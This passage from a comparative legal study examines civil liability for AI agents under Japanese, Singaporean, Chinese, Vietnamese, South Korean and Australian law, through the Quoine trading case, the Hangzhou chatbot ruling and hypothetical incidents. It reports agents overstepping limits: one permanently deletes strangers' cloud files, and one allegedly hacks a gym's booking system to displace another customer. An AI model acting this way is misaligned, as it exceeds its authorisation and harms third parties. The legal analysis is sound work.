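A victim who has to prove negligence needs records that the defendants hold. Japanese courts can order the holder of a document to produce it. If a party to the case refuses, or destroys the document to keep it from the other side, the court may accept the opponent's account of what it contained. If the underlying fact would be extremely hard for the opponent to prove any other way, the court may accept that fact as well.

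This sanction is strong, but it applies only to parties to the case. A company outside the case that disobeys an order faces only a fine. The victims in incident B would therefore do well to sue both the provider and the deployer, since either might hold the decisive log.

Companies can refuse to produce technical or professional secrets that deserve protection. Under a 2008 Supreme Court decision, the judge weighs the harm that disclosure would do against the importance of the document and the nature of the case. Members of the study group worried that some defendants would rather pay than disclose how their AI works, which might satisfy the victim but would keep others from learning what had gone wrong. They suggested coordinating civil procedure with how regulators collect safety information.

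Judges can also infer negligence from other facts. In 1996, the Supreme Court held that a doctor who ignores the precautions in a drug's package insert is presumed negligent if an accident results, unless there was a good reason. By analogy, the victims in incident B could ask the court to presume negligence if the deployer had switched off a confirmation step contrary to the provider's instructions. However, METI treats such presumptions as exceptional and lists a threat to life or health among the factors favouring them, so the argument is much weaker when the harm is deleted files.

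In product liability cases, some courts have presumed a defect when a product malfunctioned and caused harm while the claimant was using it normally. This presumption is harder to apply to a machine that varies its own behaviour, because its designers may have intended a movement that looks odd.

Before parliament passed the Product Liability Act, lawyers asked for a statutory presumption of defect. The government replied that judges could draw inferences in individual cases, according to 中村 (2025), a claimants' lawyer who addressed the Consumer Commission in *実務家から見た製造物責任法改正の必要性*. The EU's new directive requires courts to presume a defect in certain situations, but in Japan the individual judge still decides whether to infer one.

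A claim can fail for lack of proof of causation even when negligence is clear. METI gives the example of an inspection company that used an AI with 70% accuracy when it should have used one with 90%. If accuracy means the share of dangerous objects found, the company's AI misses 30 of every 100 and the better one would have missed 10. If the better AI would also have found everything the worse one did, it would have caught 20 of those 30. There is therefore a two-in-three chance that the company's negligence caused any given injury from a missed object.

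Japanese courts require "a high degree of probability", and a two-in-three chance may not be enough. On the statistics alone, all 30 people could lose, although the company's negligence probably injured 20 of them. Some courts compromised in cases about Minamata disease, a form of mercury poisoning. In 1994, an Osaka court awarded certain claimants between 15% and 40% of a base amount, depending on how likely they were to have the disease. Under that approach, each of the 30 would receive two-thirds of their loss. METI thinks this method has only a limited role in AI cases, partly because the probabilities are difficult to estimate.

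### Who decides the category

The provider describes in its contract and manual how customers should use the agent, and the deployer decides whether anyone will check the results. If harm follows, a judge decides whether the agent met the tests.

The provider and the deployer will often want the agent classified differently. A provider has less to do if its agent is assistive, so it has a reason to write in its terms that customers must verify everything. A deployer that has removed its human reviewers will argue that the agent was dependable. METI's second category covers only AI that the provider supplied to replace human judgment, so a court may have to decide which document to rely on when a sales brochure promises autonomy but the contract disclaims it.

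Shirane and Yasuda (2026), in *経済産業省による「AI利活用における民事責任の解釈適用に関する手引き」の公表*, doubt that agents will always fit METI's two categories. One solution would be to classify each task separately, since the categories depend on how a business uses AI. The agent in incident B might be reliable enough to sort files without supervision but not to delete them permanently. The deployer would then have had to keep a person in charge of deletions.

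A business cannot reach the second category merely by removing human review. If the agent performs worse than a reasonable person, a court should treat it as assistive, and the lack of human review may itself be negligent. This rule is the scheme's best protection against careless automation. But the human benchmark is hard to apply to a general-purpose agent, which may do many different tasks. It also measures overall performance, so an agent that rarely errs might pass even if no sensible person would make the few errors it does.

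For agents that do pass, the scheme can discourage human review, because a seller that adds it could end up worse off than one that does not. Suppose two course sellers use the same highly accurate agent. One has a clerk read each answer before it goes out, and the other sends the answers automatically. If both send the same wrong answer, the first seller may be liable because its clerk was careless, while the second can defend itself by showing that it built and ran its process well.

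The study group considered a similar problem when it discussed the lawyer with the invented precedents. One opinion was that people become less attentive when they work with advanced AI, so courts should not be too quick to find a professional negligent for missing its mistakes. Courts could instead judge how well the professional decided when to rely on the AI. If they took the same view of the clerk, the first seller would have less reason to stop checking, but more victims would have no claim.

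The victims in incident B have no strictly liable defendant, unlike the injured customer in the bag case, who can at least sue the manufacturer for selling a bag with a blade in it.

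## Singapore: the Quoine trading case and the 2026 framework for AI agents

Singapore, like Japan and England, has no general statute on liability for AI. It has an appeal judgment on a disastrous trade that two programs made with no human watching, and official guidance on how businesses should design and supervise software agents. The judgment makes it hard for the retailer in incident A to get out of its order. The guidance is voluntary and gives the victims in incident B no right to compensation, though it may help them prove that the deployer was careless.

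### A password change and 13 trades

The Singapore Court of Appeal decided *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* in 2020. Quoine ran an exchange where customers traded cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin and ether. To keep the market active, it also posted its own offers to buy and sell, using a program that copied prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed several passwords but forgot to update this program, which lost its price data and stopped posting offers to trade ether for bitcoin. The alert that should have reported the fault was switched off.

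Quoine had done about 98% of this kind of trading on its platform, so the number of offers slowly fell. On 19 April the platform calculated from the few offers left that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it. It automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best price available.

That price came from B2C2, an English trading firm. B2C2's software normally based its prices on the 20 best orders on the exchange. It could not run without a price, so Maxime Boonen, the director who wrote it, had given it a fallback of 10 bitcoin for each ether it sold. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth roughly 12 bitcoin. One of the two customers owned only about 13.5 bitcoin, but the platform did not check whether customers could pay.

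Quoine discovered the trades the next day, considered the prices highly abnormal and reversed them. B2C2 sued for breach of contract, because Quoine's terms made a completed order "irreversible".

Quoine relied on a risk statement on its website, which reserved a right to cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". The court held that the statement never became part of the contract, because Quoine had uploaded it without telling users that their terms had changed, and it looked like just a summary of risks. Even if it had been a term, it would have covered only prices the system had miscalculated, and B2C2's software had quoted exactly the price Boonen gave it. The judges also refused to imply a right to cancel, since it would have contradicted the express term.

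Quoine's remaining defence was that the trades were invalid because its customers had bought by mistake. Four of the five judges rejected it. B2C2 still did not get the bitcoin back. Bitcoin's price had risen so much by the time of the trial that the trial judge thought ordering Quoine to return it would be too harsh. The judge left damages for a later hearing.

### Whose knowledge counts

Singapore law gives two kinds of relief when one party to a contract makes a mistake. At common law, the contract is void if the other party actually knew of a mistake about a fundamental term. In equity, a more flexible body of rules, a court can set the contract aside if the other party ought to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. English law probably recognises only the common law kind.

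Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades while they were happening, so Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon, writing for the majority, looked at what Boonen knew when he wrote the software. B2C2's program was deterministic and could do only what he had programmed it to do. The majority asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a party making a mistake would ever accept his fallback price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that.

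The majority also counted anything the programmer, or whoever was running the program, learned before the contract was made. Otherwise a firm could discover that its customers were making a mistake and leave its software running.

Boonen had no such knowledge. He had reduced the fallback from a very high figure to 50 bitcoin and then to 10, and the trial judge accepted that he mainly wanted to keep the software working in unusual conditions. He had not seen trading at that price as a real possibility. The majority added that the customers had wrongly assumed the platform would work properly, and that this was not a mistake about a term of the contract.

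Jonathan Mance, a former deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. His test was what any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades. He found the answer easy because Boonen had e-mailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have let Quoine undo the trades under the rules of equity. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". The majority considered that the e-mail showed only what Boonen thought afterwards, and that his surprise suggested he had not planned to exploit a fault.

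Quoine had proposed a similar test, in which the court would imagine the traders meeting on the floor of an exchange. The majority called this artificial because the parties had chosen to trade without reviewing each deal. But the majority's test is also artificial, because it is met only if the programmer foresaw that every trade at a certain price would be a mistake, which an honest programmer will almost never have done.

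The majority's stronger argument is that traders need certainty that their trades will stand. B2C2's software had already sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. Mance answered that a court could refuse relief where it would harm an innocent third party. That protects the later buyers, but it leaves a trader unsure whether a surprisingly good deal will be reversed.

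### Agents whose steps no programmer chose

The majority confined its rule to deterministic programs. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further, particularly for a computer that could "be said to have a mind of its own".

In incident A, the retailer would probably lose under the rule if the seller's ordering system follows fixed rules, unless one of the seller's staff noticed the odd order before the system accepted it.

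The retailer does have one advantage over Quoine's customers. Its agent got a term of the contract, the quantity, wrong, whereas both programs in *Quoine* worked as their programmers intended. The majority said the parties accepted what their algorithms did at least while the algorithms stayed within "their programmed parameters". The retailer could argue that its agent had gone outside those parameters, particularly if it had exceeded a maximum order size, but the retailer would still have to show what the seller knew.

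The rule is hardest to apply if the seller also uses an AI agent. Suppose this agent writes in its log that the order is a hundred times the usual size and probably an error, and then accepts it. No programmer chose that step. The developer trained the model without hearing of the retailer, the provider wrote general instructions, and the seller's staff only told the agent to process orders. A court that looks for a person who knew of the mistake will find nobody, even though the warning is in the seller's records.

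If a court treated the program's log as the seller's knowledge, it would face two problems. The law normally attributes an agent's knowledge to its principal, but a program is not a legal agent. The log may also be an unreliable account of why the program acted. Mance's test avoids both problems because it depends only on how a reasonable trader would judge the facts of the order. Under Article 8 of the UN Model Law, a court would similarly consider what the other party ought to have known. Singapore's Electronic Transactions Act doesn't settle the matter, because its provision on automated messages establishes only that a lack of human review does not by itself invalidate a contract.

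The majority thought existing law could resolve the case before it and that any fundamental redesign might be better left to the legislature. Until the legislature acts, businesses can protect themselves by contract. The majority noted that these traders had not negotiated a right to review or confirm their deals.

### The four parts of the framework

Official guidance on agents came six years after *Quoine*. Computer Weekly reports that Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, announced it at Davos on 22 January 2026. More than 60 companies commented on the first version. IMDA then published version 1.5 of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) on 20 May and updated it on 5 June. The framework is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them.

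The first part, "Assess and bound the risks upfront", begins with whether an agent should do the job at all. IMDA recommends considering how much harm an error would cause, whether anyone could reverse it and what data the agent can reach. The organisation should then give the agent only the tools and access it needs. IMDA prefers technical barriers to written instructions, since an agent told not to delete files may still do so unless its access is read-only.

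IMDA's example is Dayos, a software company that sorted its internal IT requests by risk. Its agent handles about 60% of them, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a solution, which an engineer must approve. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

Each agent should also have its own verifiable identity, linked to a person, a department or a supervising agent. The organisation should keep a central register of these identities and record whom each agent is acting for. Users should generally not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. In incident B, such records could help the victims find out whose agent deleted their files, if the cloud company's logs captured the agent's identity.

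Under the second part, "Make humans meaningfully accountable", actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual for the agent should need a person's approval. IMDA's examples of irreversible actions include permanently deleting data and making payments. Reviewers tire of approving requests, and one who never refuses may not be reading them. Organisations should therefore track how often reviewers refuse requests and how long they take to decide.

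IMDA also suggests that the system refuse an action by default when the human supervisor is unreachable. This default would have stopped the agent in the working group's example from deploying a bug fix while the head of engineering was off work.

The third part, "Implement technical controls and processes", covers testing and monitoring. An organisation should test the final result and the whole sequence of steps, including whether the agent picks the right tools and asks for approval when it should. The organisation should repeat the tests because an agent may respond differently to the same input. IMDA describes a trial with Google in which an agent helped people apply for social assistance. The agent often included personal details that the application did not need, sometimes because it treated everything it had been given as required.

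After testing, the organisation should release the agent gradually, watch for unusual behaviour and keep logs that nobody can delete. It should also review significant changes, such as a new model. IMDA has since added a starter kit for testing agents, which checks the tools they use, the data they access and the decisions they make (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*). AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) reports that IMDA announced an accreditation scheme for AI testing firms on the same day, 14 October.

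Under the last part, "Enable end-user responsibility", customers should know that they are dealing with an agent, what it is allowed to do and which person to contact if it goes wrong. Employees who work with agents should learn how they typically fail, and should keep enough skill to do the job when an agent is unavailable.

### Accountability along the supply chain

IMDA puts most of the responsibility on deployers, who "remain accountable" for what their agents do. Within a deployer's organisation, senior managers decide what agents may be used for, product teams build and test them, security staff protect them, and users follow the rules and report faults.

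The framework discusses developers and providers mainly in terms of what the deployer should demand from them. The deployer should ask them to disclose what the agent can do and how it handles data, and to supply features such as secure log-ins and records of the agent's actions. Contracts should set out each side's obligations in areas such as security, performance and data protection. If a provider will not agree, the deployer should consider another product or give the agent less to do. A company that builds an agent for its own use is both developer and deployer.

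End users have a smaller share. IMDA suggests telling them clearly what they are responsible for, which may include double-checking the agent's answers.

This division works well for a bank that can negotiate with its suppliers, but a small firm that rents an agent on standard terms can do little but accept them or go without. Accountability in this sense is a management principle, so it does not determine how a court would split the 83,000 euros lost in incident B.

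### A voluntary code

IMDA's recommendations are mostly things that organisations "should consider". Organisations face no penalty for ignoring them, and the framework does not mention compensation. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) lists Singapore's guidance on agents as voluntary.

Members of Parliament have asked whether this is enough. In May, Sylvia Lim, an opposition MP, asked what would turn the "voluntary code" into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors (Ministry of Digital Development and Information [MDDI], 2026). The next day another MP, Cai Yinzhou, asked MDDI whether it was considering strict liability for harm that occurs despite reasonable precautions. Singapore has not adopted either measure. CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reports that the government was studying such safeguards in October. AsiaOne's *Who answers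 for AI agents?* (2026) reports that a minister told Parliament in November that the government was working with industry and other countries on safeguards and standards for agents.

### The framework as evidence of reasonable care

For now, the victims in incident B would have to sue in negligence. Singapore's courts are more open than England's to claims for financial loss. In *Spandeck Engineering v Defence Science and Technology Agency* (2007), the Court of Appeal adopted a single test for a duty of care for all types of damage, based on foreseeability, proximity and policy. The firm's claim for 80,000 euros would therefore not fail merely because the loss was financial. However, proximity is usually harder to prove for such losses, and the deployer had no dealings with the firm.

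If the court found a duty, it would have to decide what a reasonable deployer would have done. IMDA's working group on legal responsibility found such standards hard to define for agents, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *IMDA Issues Discussion Paper on Allocation of Legal Responsibility for AI Agents*. The framework is an obvious source for a standard, because common law judges often consider industry practice and official guidance without treating either as decisive.

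The victims could cite the framework as evidence that the deletion was foreseeable, because it lists disruption to connected systems among the known risks of agents. It also recommends human approval before permanent deletion, which suggests that the precaution was practical and that a careful business would have known about it.

A deployer that had followed the framework could cite it in its defence, along with records of its tests, permissions and approvals. But the recommendations are flexible enough that both sides could cite them. IMDA accepts that some risk will always remain and lets each organisation decide whether that risk is tolerable. A court should be slow to adopt this as the legal standard, because the organisation would then decide how much risk to impose on strangers who gain nothing from its agent.

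The clearest support for using the framework in court comes from the law firm Joyce A Tan & Partners, whose guide, published by Mondaq, calls Singapore's model AI frameworks "a potentially useful reference" for the standard of care. The firm reports that no Singapore court has yet had to decide how negligence law applies to AI. IMDA does not claim in the framework that compliance would count in court, whereas Japan's METI has told businesses that following its guidelines can help them show reasonable care.

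Singapore's Parliament has given other guidance this role by statute. Under the Road Traffic Act, either side in a civil case can rely on a breach of the Highway Code as evidence for or against liability, although the breach is not in itself an offence. No equivalent provision covers the AI framework.

On 6 November 2026, Singapore's cyber and digital agencies warned that users of personal agents may be liable for what the agents do, depending on the circumstances and the applicable law (EconoTimes, *Singapore Advisory Flags Legal Risks as Personal AI Agents Act*, 2026). The warning is about existing law and creates no new liability, but it makes it harder for a user to argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

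### The framework as a contract term

Businesses can make the framework's recommendations binding on each other by putting them in a contract. A deployer might require its provider to block permanent deletion unless a person approves it, and to keep logs for a year. If the provider broke either promise, the deployer could sue without proving what reasonable care requires.

A general promise to "comply with the framework" would protect a customer less, because a provider can truthfully say that it considered a measure and decided against it. A page on the provider's website endorsing the framework might have no contractual force. Quoine's risk statement failed partly because users had no reason to read it as a change to their contract, and a customer who relied on such a page could face the same objection.

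Contract terms will rarely help the victims in incident B. Singapore's Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act lets someone outside a contract enforce a term meant to benefit them, but the parties can exclude this right, and commercial contracts often do.

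## China, Vietnam, South Korea and Australia: courts, new statutes and reviews

Singapore's framework for agents is not binding, but a court and two legislatures elsewhere in the Asia-Pacific have made binding decisions about AI, and they differ on who should pay for harm. The Hangzhou Internet Court in China held that the company behind a chatbot is liable for false answers only if it was careless. Vietnam requires a business that uses a high-risk AI system to pay for harm the system causes, even if the business followed every rule. South Korea's AI statute imposes duties on companies but gives victims no express right to compensation. Australia has so far relied on its general consumer law.

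### The chatbot that promised 100,000 yuan

On 29 June 2025, a man named Liang asked a Chinese chatbot about applying to a university, and it gave him false information about one of the university's campuses. When Liang corrected it, the chatbot maintained that the campus existed and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. After Liang showed it the admissions information from the university's website, it replied that it had been wrong and suggested that he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. He did, claiming 9,999 yuan from the technology company that developed and ran the chatbot.

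The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed. In *全国首例生成式AI"幻觉"引发侵权之诉*, a report for the newspaper People's Court Daily, Song Duoyun and Wu Yong'an (2026) call the case China's first lawsuit over harm from an AI "hallucination", a false statement that a model presents as fact. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), a commentary by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, the court ruled in December 2025, and the judgment was not public two months later.

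The court gave four reasons why the promise did not bind the company:

- A program is not a person in Chinese law, so it cannot make a promise of its own or act as the company's agent, representative or messenger.
- The company had not used the chatbot as a tool to set or communicate terms.
- Ordinary expectations and business practice gave Liang no good reason to rely on a randomly generated promise.
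- Nothing suggested that the company had ever told the public it would stand by whatever the chatbot generated.

A chatbot's lack of legal personality cannot settle such cases by itself, since a car park's ticket machine is not a person either and still binds the operator. The company's purpose in using the chatbot matters more. The retailer in incident A connected its agent to an ordering system so that it would place orders, and under China's E-Commerce Law a contract concluded by an automated system binds the party that uses the system. Liang's case would therefore give the retailer little help. A chatbot that explains an airline's own refund rules falls between Liang's case and the retailer's, because the airline provides it to tell customers about their contracts.

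### Why the court required fault

Liang also argued that the false information had misled him and caused him loss. The court applied the general fault-based rule in Article 1165(1) of the Civil Code rather than product liability, which does not depend on fault. China's interim measures on generative AI describe it as a service, and the court held that it was not a product under the Product Quality Law.

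Song and Wu report that the court also said a general chatbot has no specific purpose and no quality standard that an inspector could apply, and that the information it generates is not usually highly dangerous. The court reasoned that the provider has too little ability to foresee and control the chatbot's output, and that strict liability might burden providers unduly and hold back the industry. Xiao Wan, who heads the court's cross-border trade tribunal, warned of a "chilling effect" if courts imposed heavy liability while the technology was still young.

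These reasons apply better to generated text than to an agent's actions. A program sold to tidy cloud storage has a specific purpose, and a tester can count how often it deletes the wrong files. A provider's inability to control its system fully is also a reason for strict liability, which the EU has adopted for software. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University who praised the Hangzhou ruling, acknowledged that Chinese scholars are sharply divided on the question.

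### The care a provider has to show

The court described three layers of care. They differ in how much they demand:

- A provider must strictly review its output for toxic, harmful or illegal content. Cheng describes this as a duty to achieve a result, so the provider is at fault as soon as the system generates such content.
- It must tell users prominently that answers may be wrong, and give an immediate warning in particular situations where a user's major interests are at stake.
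- It must take the technical measures that are usual in the industry to make answers more accurate. It does not have to guarantee that they are accurate.

The defendant had put notices on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat interface. It used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents and gives them to the model before it answers. CTILS adds that the company had completed the security filings and assessments that Chinese law requires. The court found that this was reasonable care.

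According to CTILS, a provider generally has to meet only the average level of the market, though the court expected more in healthcare, psychological counselling and emotional companionship. This standard is lenient in a young industry, because a Chinese provider could point to its competitors' equally weak safeguards. That defence failed for the American tug owner in *The T.J. Hooper*. The warning requirement also does little for people who don't use the agent. Liang saw the notices, but the victims in incident B never used the agent and so could not have been warned through its interface.

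Liang would probably have lost even under strict liability. He said he had missed a chance to apply and had spent money checking the facts, but Song and Wu report that he produced no valid evidence of either loss. The court also found that the false answer had not materially affected his decision about where to apply.

Part of the court's reasoning is more encouraging for the small firm in incident B. The court classified Liang's loss as purely economic and held that causing such a loss is not unlawful in itself, so the claimant must show that the defendant breached a duty of care. This makes a claim harder but still possible. If the firm could prove that the deployer had carelessly given its agent too much access, it could at least argue for recovering its 80,000 euros.

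Other Chinese courts don't have to follow the decision. Still, the law firm Gowling WLG sees a clear direction in recent rulings, which it describes as strict on illegal content and transparency but "pragmatic on accuracy".

### China's 2026 policy on agents

Since the Hangzhou case, which involved a chatbot, official policy has turned to programs that can take actions. On 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and two other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents (Xinhua, *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents*, 2026). In the administration's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions* (2026), an official named privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control among the risks.

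The guidelines, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, call for a clear division between decisions that only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation and those the agent may make alone. The user should keep the final say, and the agent should not exceed its authorisation. In key settings, the agencies want verifiable records of agents' actions. The agencies plan filing requirements, testing and product recalls for sensitive sectors, but mostly self-assessment and platform rules for everyday and office use.

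The section on security and governance contains no compensation rule. It leaves platforms and service providers to set out each side's rights and responsibilities in user agreements, which do not cover third parties. The guidelines could still help a claimant prove fault, as Singapore's framework could, because the regulator has publicly named unauthorised actions as a risk. But the rule on authorisation mainly protects the user. If the deployer in incident B had authorised its agent to delete anything that looked unused, the agent would have stayed within its authorisation when it destroyed other people's files.

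### Vietnam: the deployer pays first

Vietnam's National Assembly passed its Law on Artificial Intelligence on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. Article 29 requires a person or company that breaks the law and causes damage to pay compensation under ordinary civil law. Unusually, Article 29(2) requires the deployer of a high-risk system to compensate the victim when the system causes damage despite being managed, operated and used in accordance with the regulations.

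If a surgical robot that adjusts its own movements injures a patient, the hospital using it is liable under Article 29(2), even if the hospital and the manufacturer followed every rule. The hospital avoids liability only if the victim intentionally caused all of the damage, or if the damage resulted from force majeure or an emergency. Careful testing is not a defence, and neither is showing that the defect could not have been discovered. If an outsider hacked the system, the outsider is liable, together with any deployer or provider whose fault allowed the hack.

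Whether the hospital can recover the money depends on a phrase that the two published translations render differently. In the version from VGP, the government's news service (*Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), the deployer may ask the provider, the developer or others to reimburse it, "subject to any agreement between the parties", which suggests a right that a contract can change. In the Official Gazette's version, reprinted in Viet Nam News' *Law on Artificial Intelligence*, the deployer may do so "if there is an agreement between the parties". On that reading, a hospital whose contract does not mention reimbursement has no such right under Article 29.

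A commentary published by Conventus Law also interprets the article as requiring a contract. This is probably the safer assumption for deployers, although the Vietnamese text is authoritative. A contract requirement would leave deployers badly exposed, because a provider with strong bargaining power could leave reimbursement out of its standard terms without having to negotiate an exclusion of liability.

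An earlier draft was harder on providers. VietNamNet's *AI law draft sets out strict penalties and fake content warnings* reported that the draft treated damage from high-risk AI as damage from "sources of extreme danger", so providers and operators could both be liable without fault. Under the final law, victims have a simple claim against the business that used the system, and they can usually identify that business. But it is often the party least able to fix a faulty model. The law only encourages providers and deployers to buy insurance, so a victim could win against a small deployer that cannot pay.

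Strict liability under Article 29(2) covers systems that people ran properly. A victim who suspects careless operation would presumably plead both a breach of the law under Article 29(1) and, in case there was none, strict liability. The wording also leaves room for a deployer to try to defeat the strict liability claim by proving that it had broken the rules, though that would make little sense.

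### Which systems are high-risk

For most software agents, the risk classification matters more than the details of Article 29. Article 9 defines a high-risk system broadly, as one that can cause significant harm to life, health, or the lawful rights and interests of people and organisations, among other things. The Prime Minister's list of high-risk systems, which took effect on 15 August 2026, is much narrower than that definition. Providers classify their own systems before release.

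LuatVietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists uses such as surgical robots, automated exam marking, air traffic control and driverless vehicles. Most entries apply only if the system acts without a person's approval. The banking entry on transactions applies only if the system can create, change, confirm and approve them automatically, they are of high value under the central bank's rules, and no human reviews them first. Neither a retailer's purchasing agent nor a program that tidies cloud storage fits this description.

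The victims in incident B would therefore probably have to rely on Vietnam's Civil Code. They could argue that the agent met the broad definition in Article 9 even though it was not on the list, but a provider that had classified its agent as low-risk would cite the list in reply. The Civil Code is fairly favourable to victims because, since 2015, its general rule on compensation has not expressly required them to prove fault. They must still prove an infringement of a protected right or interest, damage and causation.

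The narrow list creates an incentive its drafters may not have intended. Human approval takes many systems off the list, so a bank can avoid both regulation and strict liability by adding a reviewer. A reviewer who checks each payment properly is useful, but if the reviewer approves hundreds of payments an hour without reading them, customers lose the benefit of Article 29(2) and gain no protection in return.

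The scheme does not cover private users. VGP's translation defines a deployer as someone who uses AI in professional, commercial or service activities, and excludes personal, non-commercial use.

### South Korea: duties without a compensation rule

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, calls it the world's first fully implemented "horizontal" AI regime, meaning it covers AI across the economy instead of one industry at a time. Most of its duties fall on companies that develop AI or use it to supply products and services.

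Article 31 deals with transparency, Article 32 with safety, Articles 33 to 35 with "high-impact" AI and Article 36 with local representatives for foreign companies, according to the article list published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI, 2026). Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (2025) reports that Article 31 requires companies to tell consumers when they have used AI to generate a product or service. The International Trade Administration (2025), an American government agency, also lists risk assessment and safety measures among the requirements.

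The *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (CSET translation, 2025) defines high-impact AI as systems that can significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights in certain fields, including energy, drinking water, healthcare, nuclear safety, transport and the assessment of job and loan applicants. Software like Workday's could easily qualify, but the purchasing agent and the storage agent in the two test incidents almost certainly would not.

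Some of the duties are soft. Article 35, quoted in full in *인공지능 영향평가 가이드라인* (2026), a Korean guideline on impact assessment, requires a company to "endeavour" to assess how a high-impact product will affect people's fundamental rights before supplying it. A claimant would struggle to prove that a company had not tried. Public bodies must give preference to assessed products, which may persuade more suppliers to carry out an assessment than the duty itself does.

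The act has articles on criminal penalties and administrative fines but none on compensation, so victims have to use the general law. Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026) lists liability for AI safety incidents "under general tort principles" among the risks that Korean companies face. South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT has announced a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

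The main tort rule, Article 750 of the Civil Act, requires an intentional or negligent unlawful act that causes damage. A breach of the AI Basic Act could be evidence of both negligence and unlawfulness, but the claimant would have to show that the breach caused the harm. A customer could plausibly argue this if they trusted a chatbot's wrong answer because the company had hidden that it was AI. The owners of the deleted files in incident B could not, because labelling the deployer's agent as AI would not have saved their files.

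Under South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act, a company that breaks the act and causes loss must prove that it was not at fault. The AI Basic Act does not shift the burden of proof in this way. South Korea's Product Liability Act, like Japan's, covers manufactured movable goods, so the provider of a cloud agent is unlikely to be strictly liable under it.

Ko Yugang, a law professor at Seoul National University, told a conference in 2025 that very few countries had created entirely new legal systems for AI. Asia Business Daily's *AI-Related Damages Require Presumption of Causation* (2025) reports a call for courts to presume the causal link. This presumption would help a victim who can show that a company was careless but not how the carelessness caused the loss, though it would not help if the company had taken reasonable care.

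### Australia: consumer law and the full fitness class

Australia has no AI statute comparable to Vietnam's or South Korea's. The Treasury reviewed how AI fits the Australian Consumer Law and concluded in October 2025 that the law was broadly suitable. Unlike the English and Japanese rules, that law expressly defines goods to include computer software, so a manufacturer can be strictly liable for a safety defect in a program. It is less clear whether an agent that customers use only online is a good or a service, a distinction on which the Treasury had consulted.

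Even if the agent in incident B counts as goods, the provider's strict liability covers only injury and damage to other goods, land or buildings. Deleted photographs are data, so the consumer would have to persuade a court that they were goods too. The consumer law is more useful against chatbots because it prohibits misleading conduct in trade or commerce, and the customer does not have to prove that the business was careless.

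None of this settles who is liable in an incident Axios reported, in which an Australian's agent allegedly hacked a booking system and displaced another customer to get its user into a full fitness class. The user had asked for a result without asking the agent to hack anything. Unlike a business deployer, he is not subject to the ban on misleading conduct, because he was a private person booking a class for himself.

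He would have a good defence to any claim or charge that depends on intention. The federal offence of unauthorised access to restricted data, for example, requires the person to intend the access and know that it is unauthorised, and a request for a place in a class proves neither. His defence would be weaker if he had told the agent to get in "by any means", or if evidence showed that he had watched it probing the system and let it continue.

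Negligence is more difficult. Under the New South Wales Civil Liability Act 2002, the test is whether the risk was foreseeable and not insignificant, and whether a reasonable person would have taken precautions. The user could say he expected the agent to join a waiting list or watch for cancellations, as a human assistant would. But he knew the class was full, so unless somebody cancelled, he could get a place only if another customer lost theirs. That kind of harm was easier to foresee than the hacking that caused it. He could easily have told the agent to ask before doing anything except joining the waiting list.

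The displaced customer would still have trouble suing him, because the loss is purely economic and Australian courts allow claims for such losses only in limited circumstances. In *Perre v Apand* (1999), the High Court allowed potato growers to recover after a company supplied diseased seed to a neighbouring farm, which shut the growers out of a valuable market. The judges gave weight to the growers' vulnerability and the company's knowledge of them. The fitness customer was equally unable to prevent the loss, but it probably amounted to the price of one class, which the gym could refund, and annoyance alone is not enough for a negligence claim.

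The user's greatest legal risk is a claim for breach of contract. If he had an account with the gym or the booking company, its terms may well have prohibited tampering with the system. Liability in contract does not usually depend on fault, and a court that treats the agent as his tool would treat the tampering as his. He could then owe the cost of restoring the bookings even if no reasonable person would have expected the agent to hack anything. His own claim would be against the agent's provider, since Australian consumer law guarantees that a business will supply services with due care and skill.

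What he does after learning the truth also matters. If he discovers before the class that the agent has removed someone and attends anyway, he can no longer say he never wanted the place on those terms. Telling the gym at once would limit the loss and his liability.

### Who faces the first claim

Of the countries compared so far, only Vietnam lets victims claim first against the deployer even when no rules were broken, and only for high-risk systems. In the EU, individuals whose loss is covered by the directive claim first against the provider, as the manufacturer of defective software. Australia does the same for software that counts as goods, but covers a narrower range of property damage.

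In China and South Korea, victims in cases like incident B have to prove fault, as they do in England, Japan and Singapore. American victims will mostly have to prove fault too, unless a court accepts that the agent is a product.

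## The same two incidents under each set of rules

In incident A, the order for 10,000 units counts as the retailer's own under the American uniform act, the UN Model Law and Singapore's case law. The retailer can avoid being bound by it only through a rule on mistakes or unexpected actions, and nearly all of those rules depend on whether the seller knew, or should have known, that the order was unintended.

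### Incident A: what the seller knew

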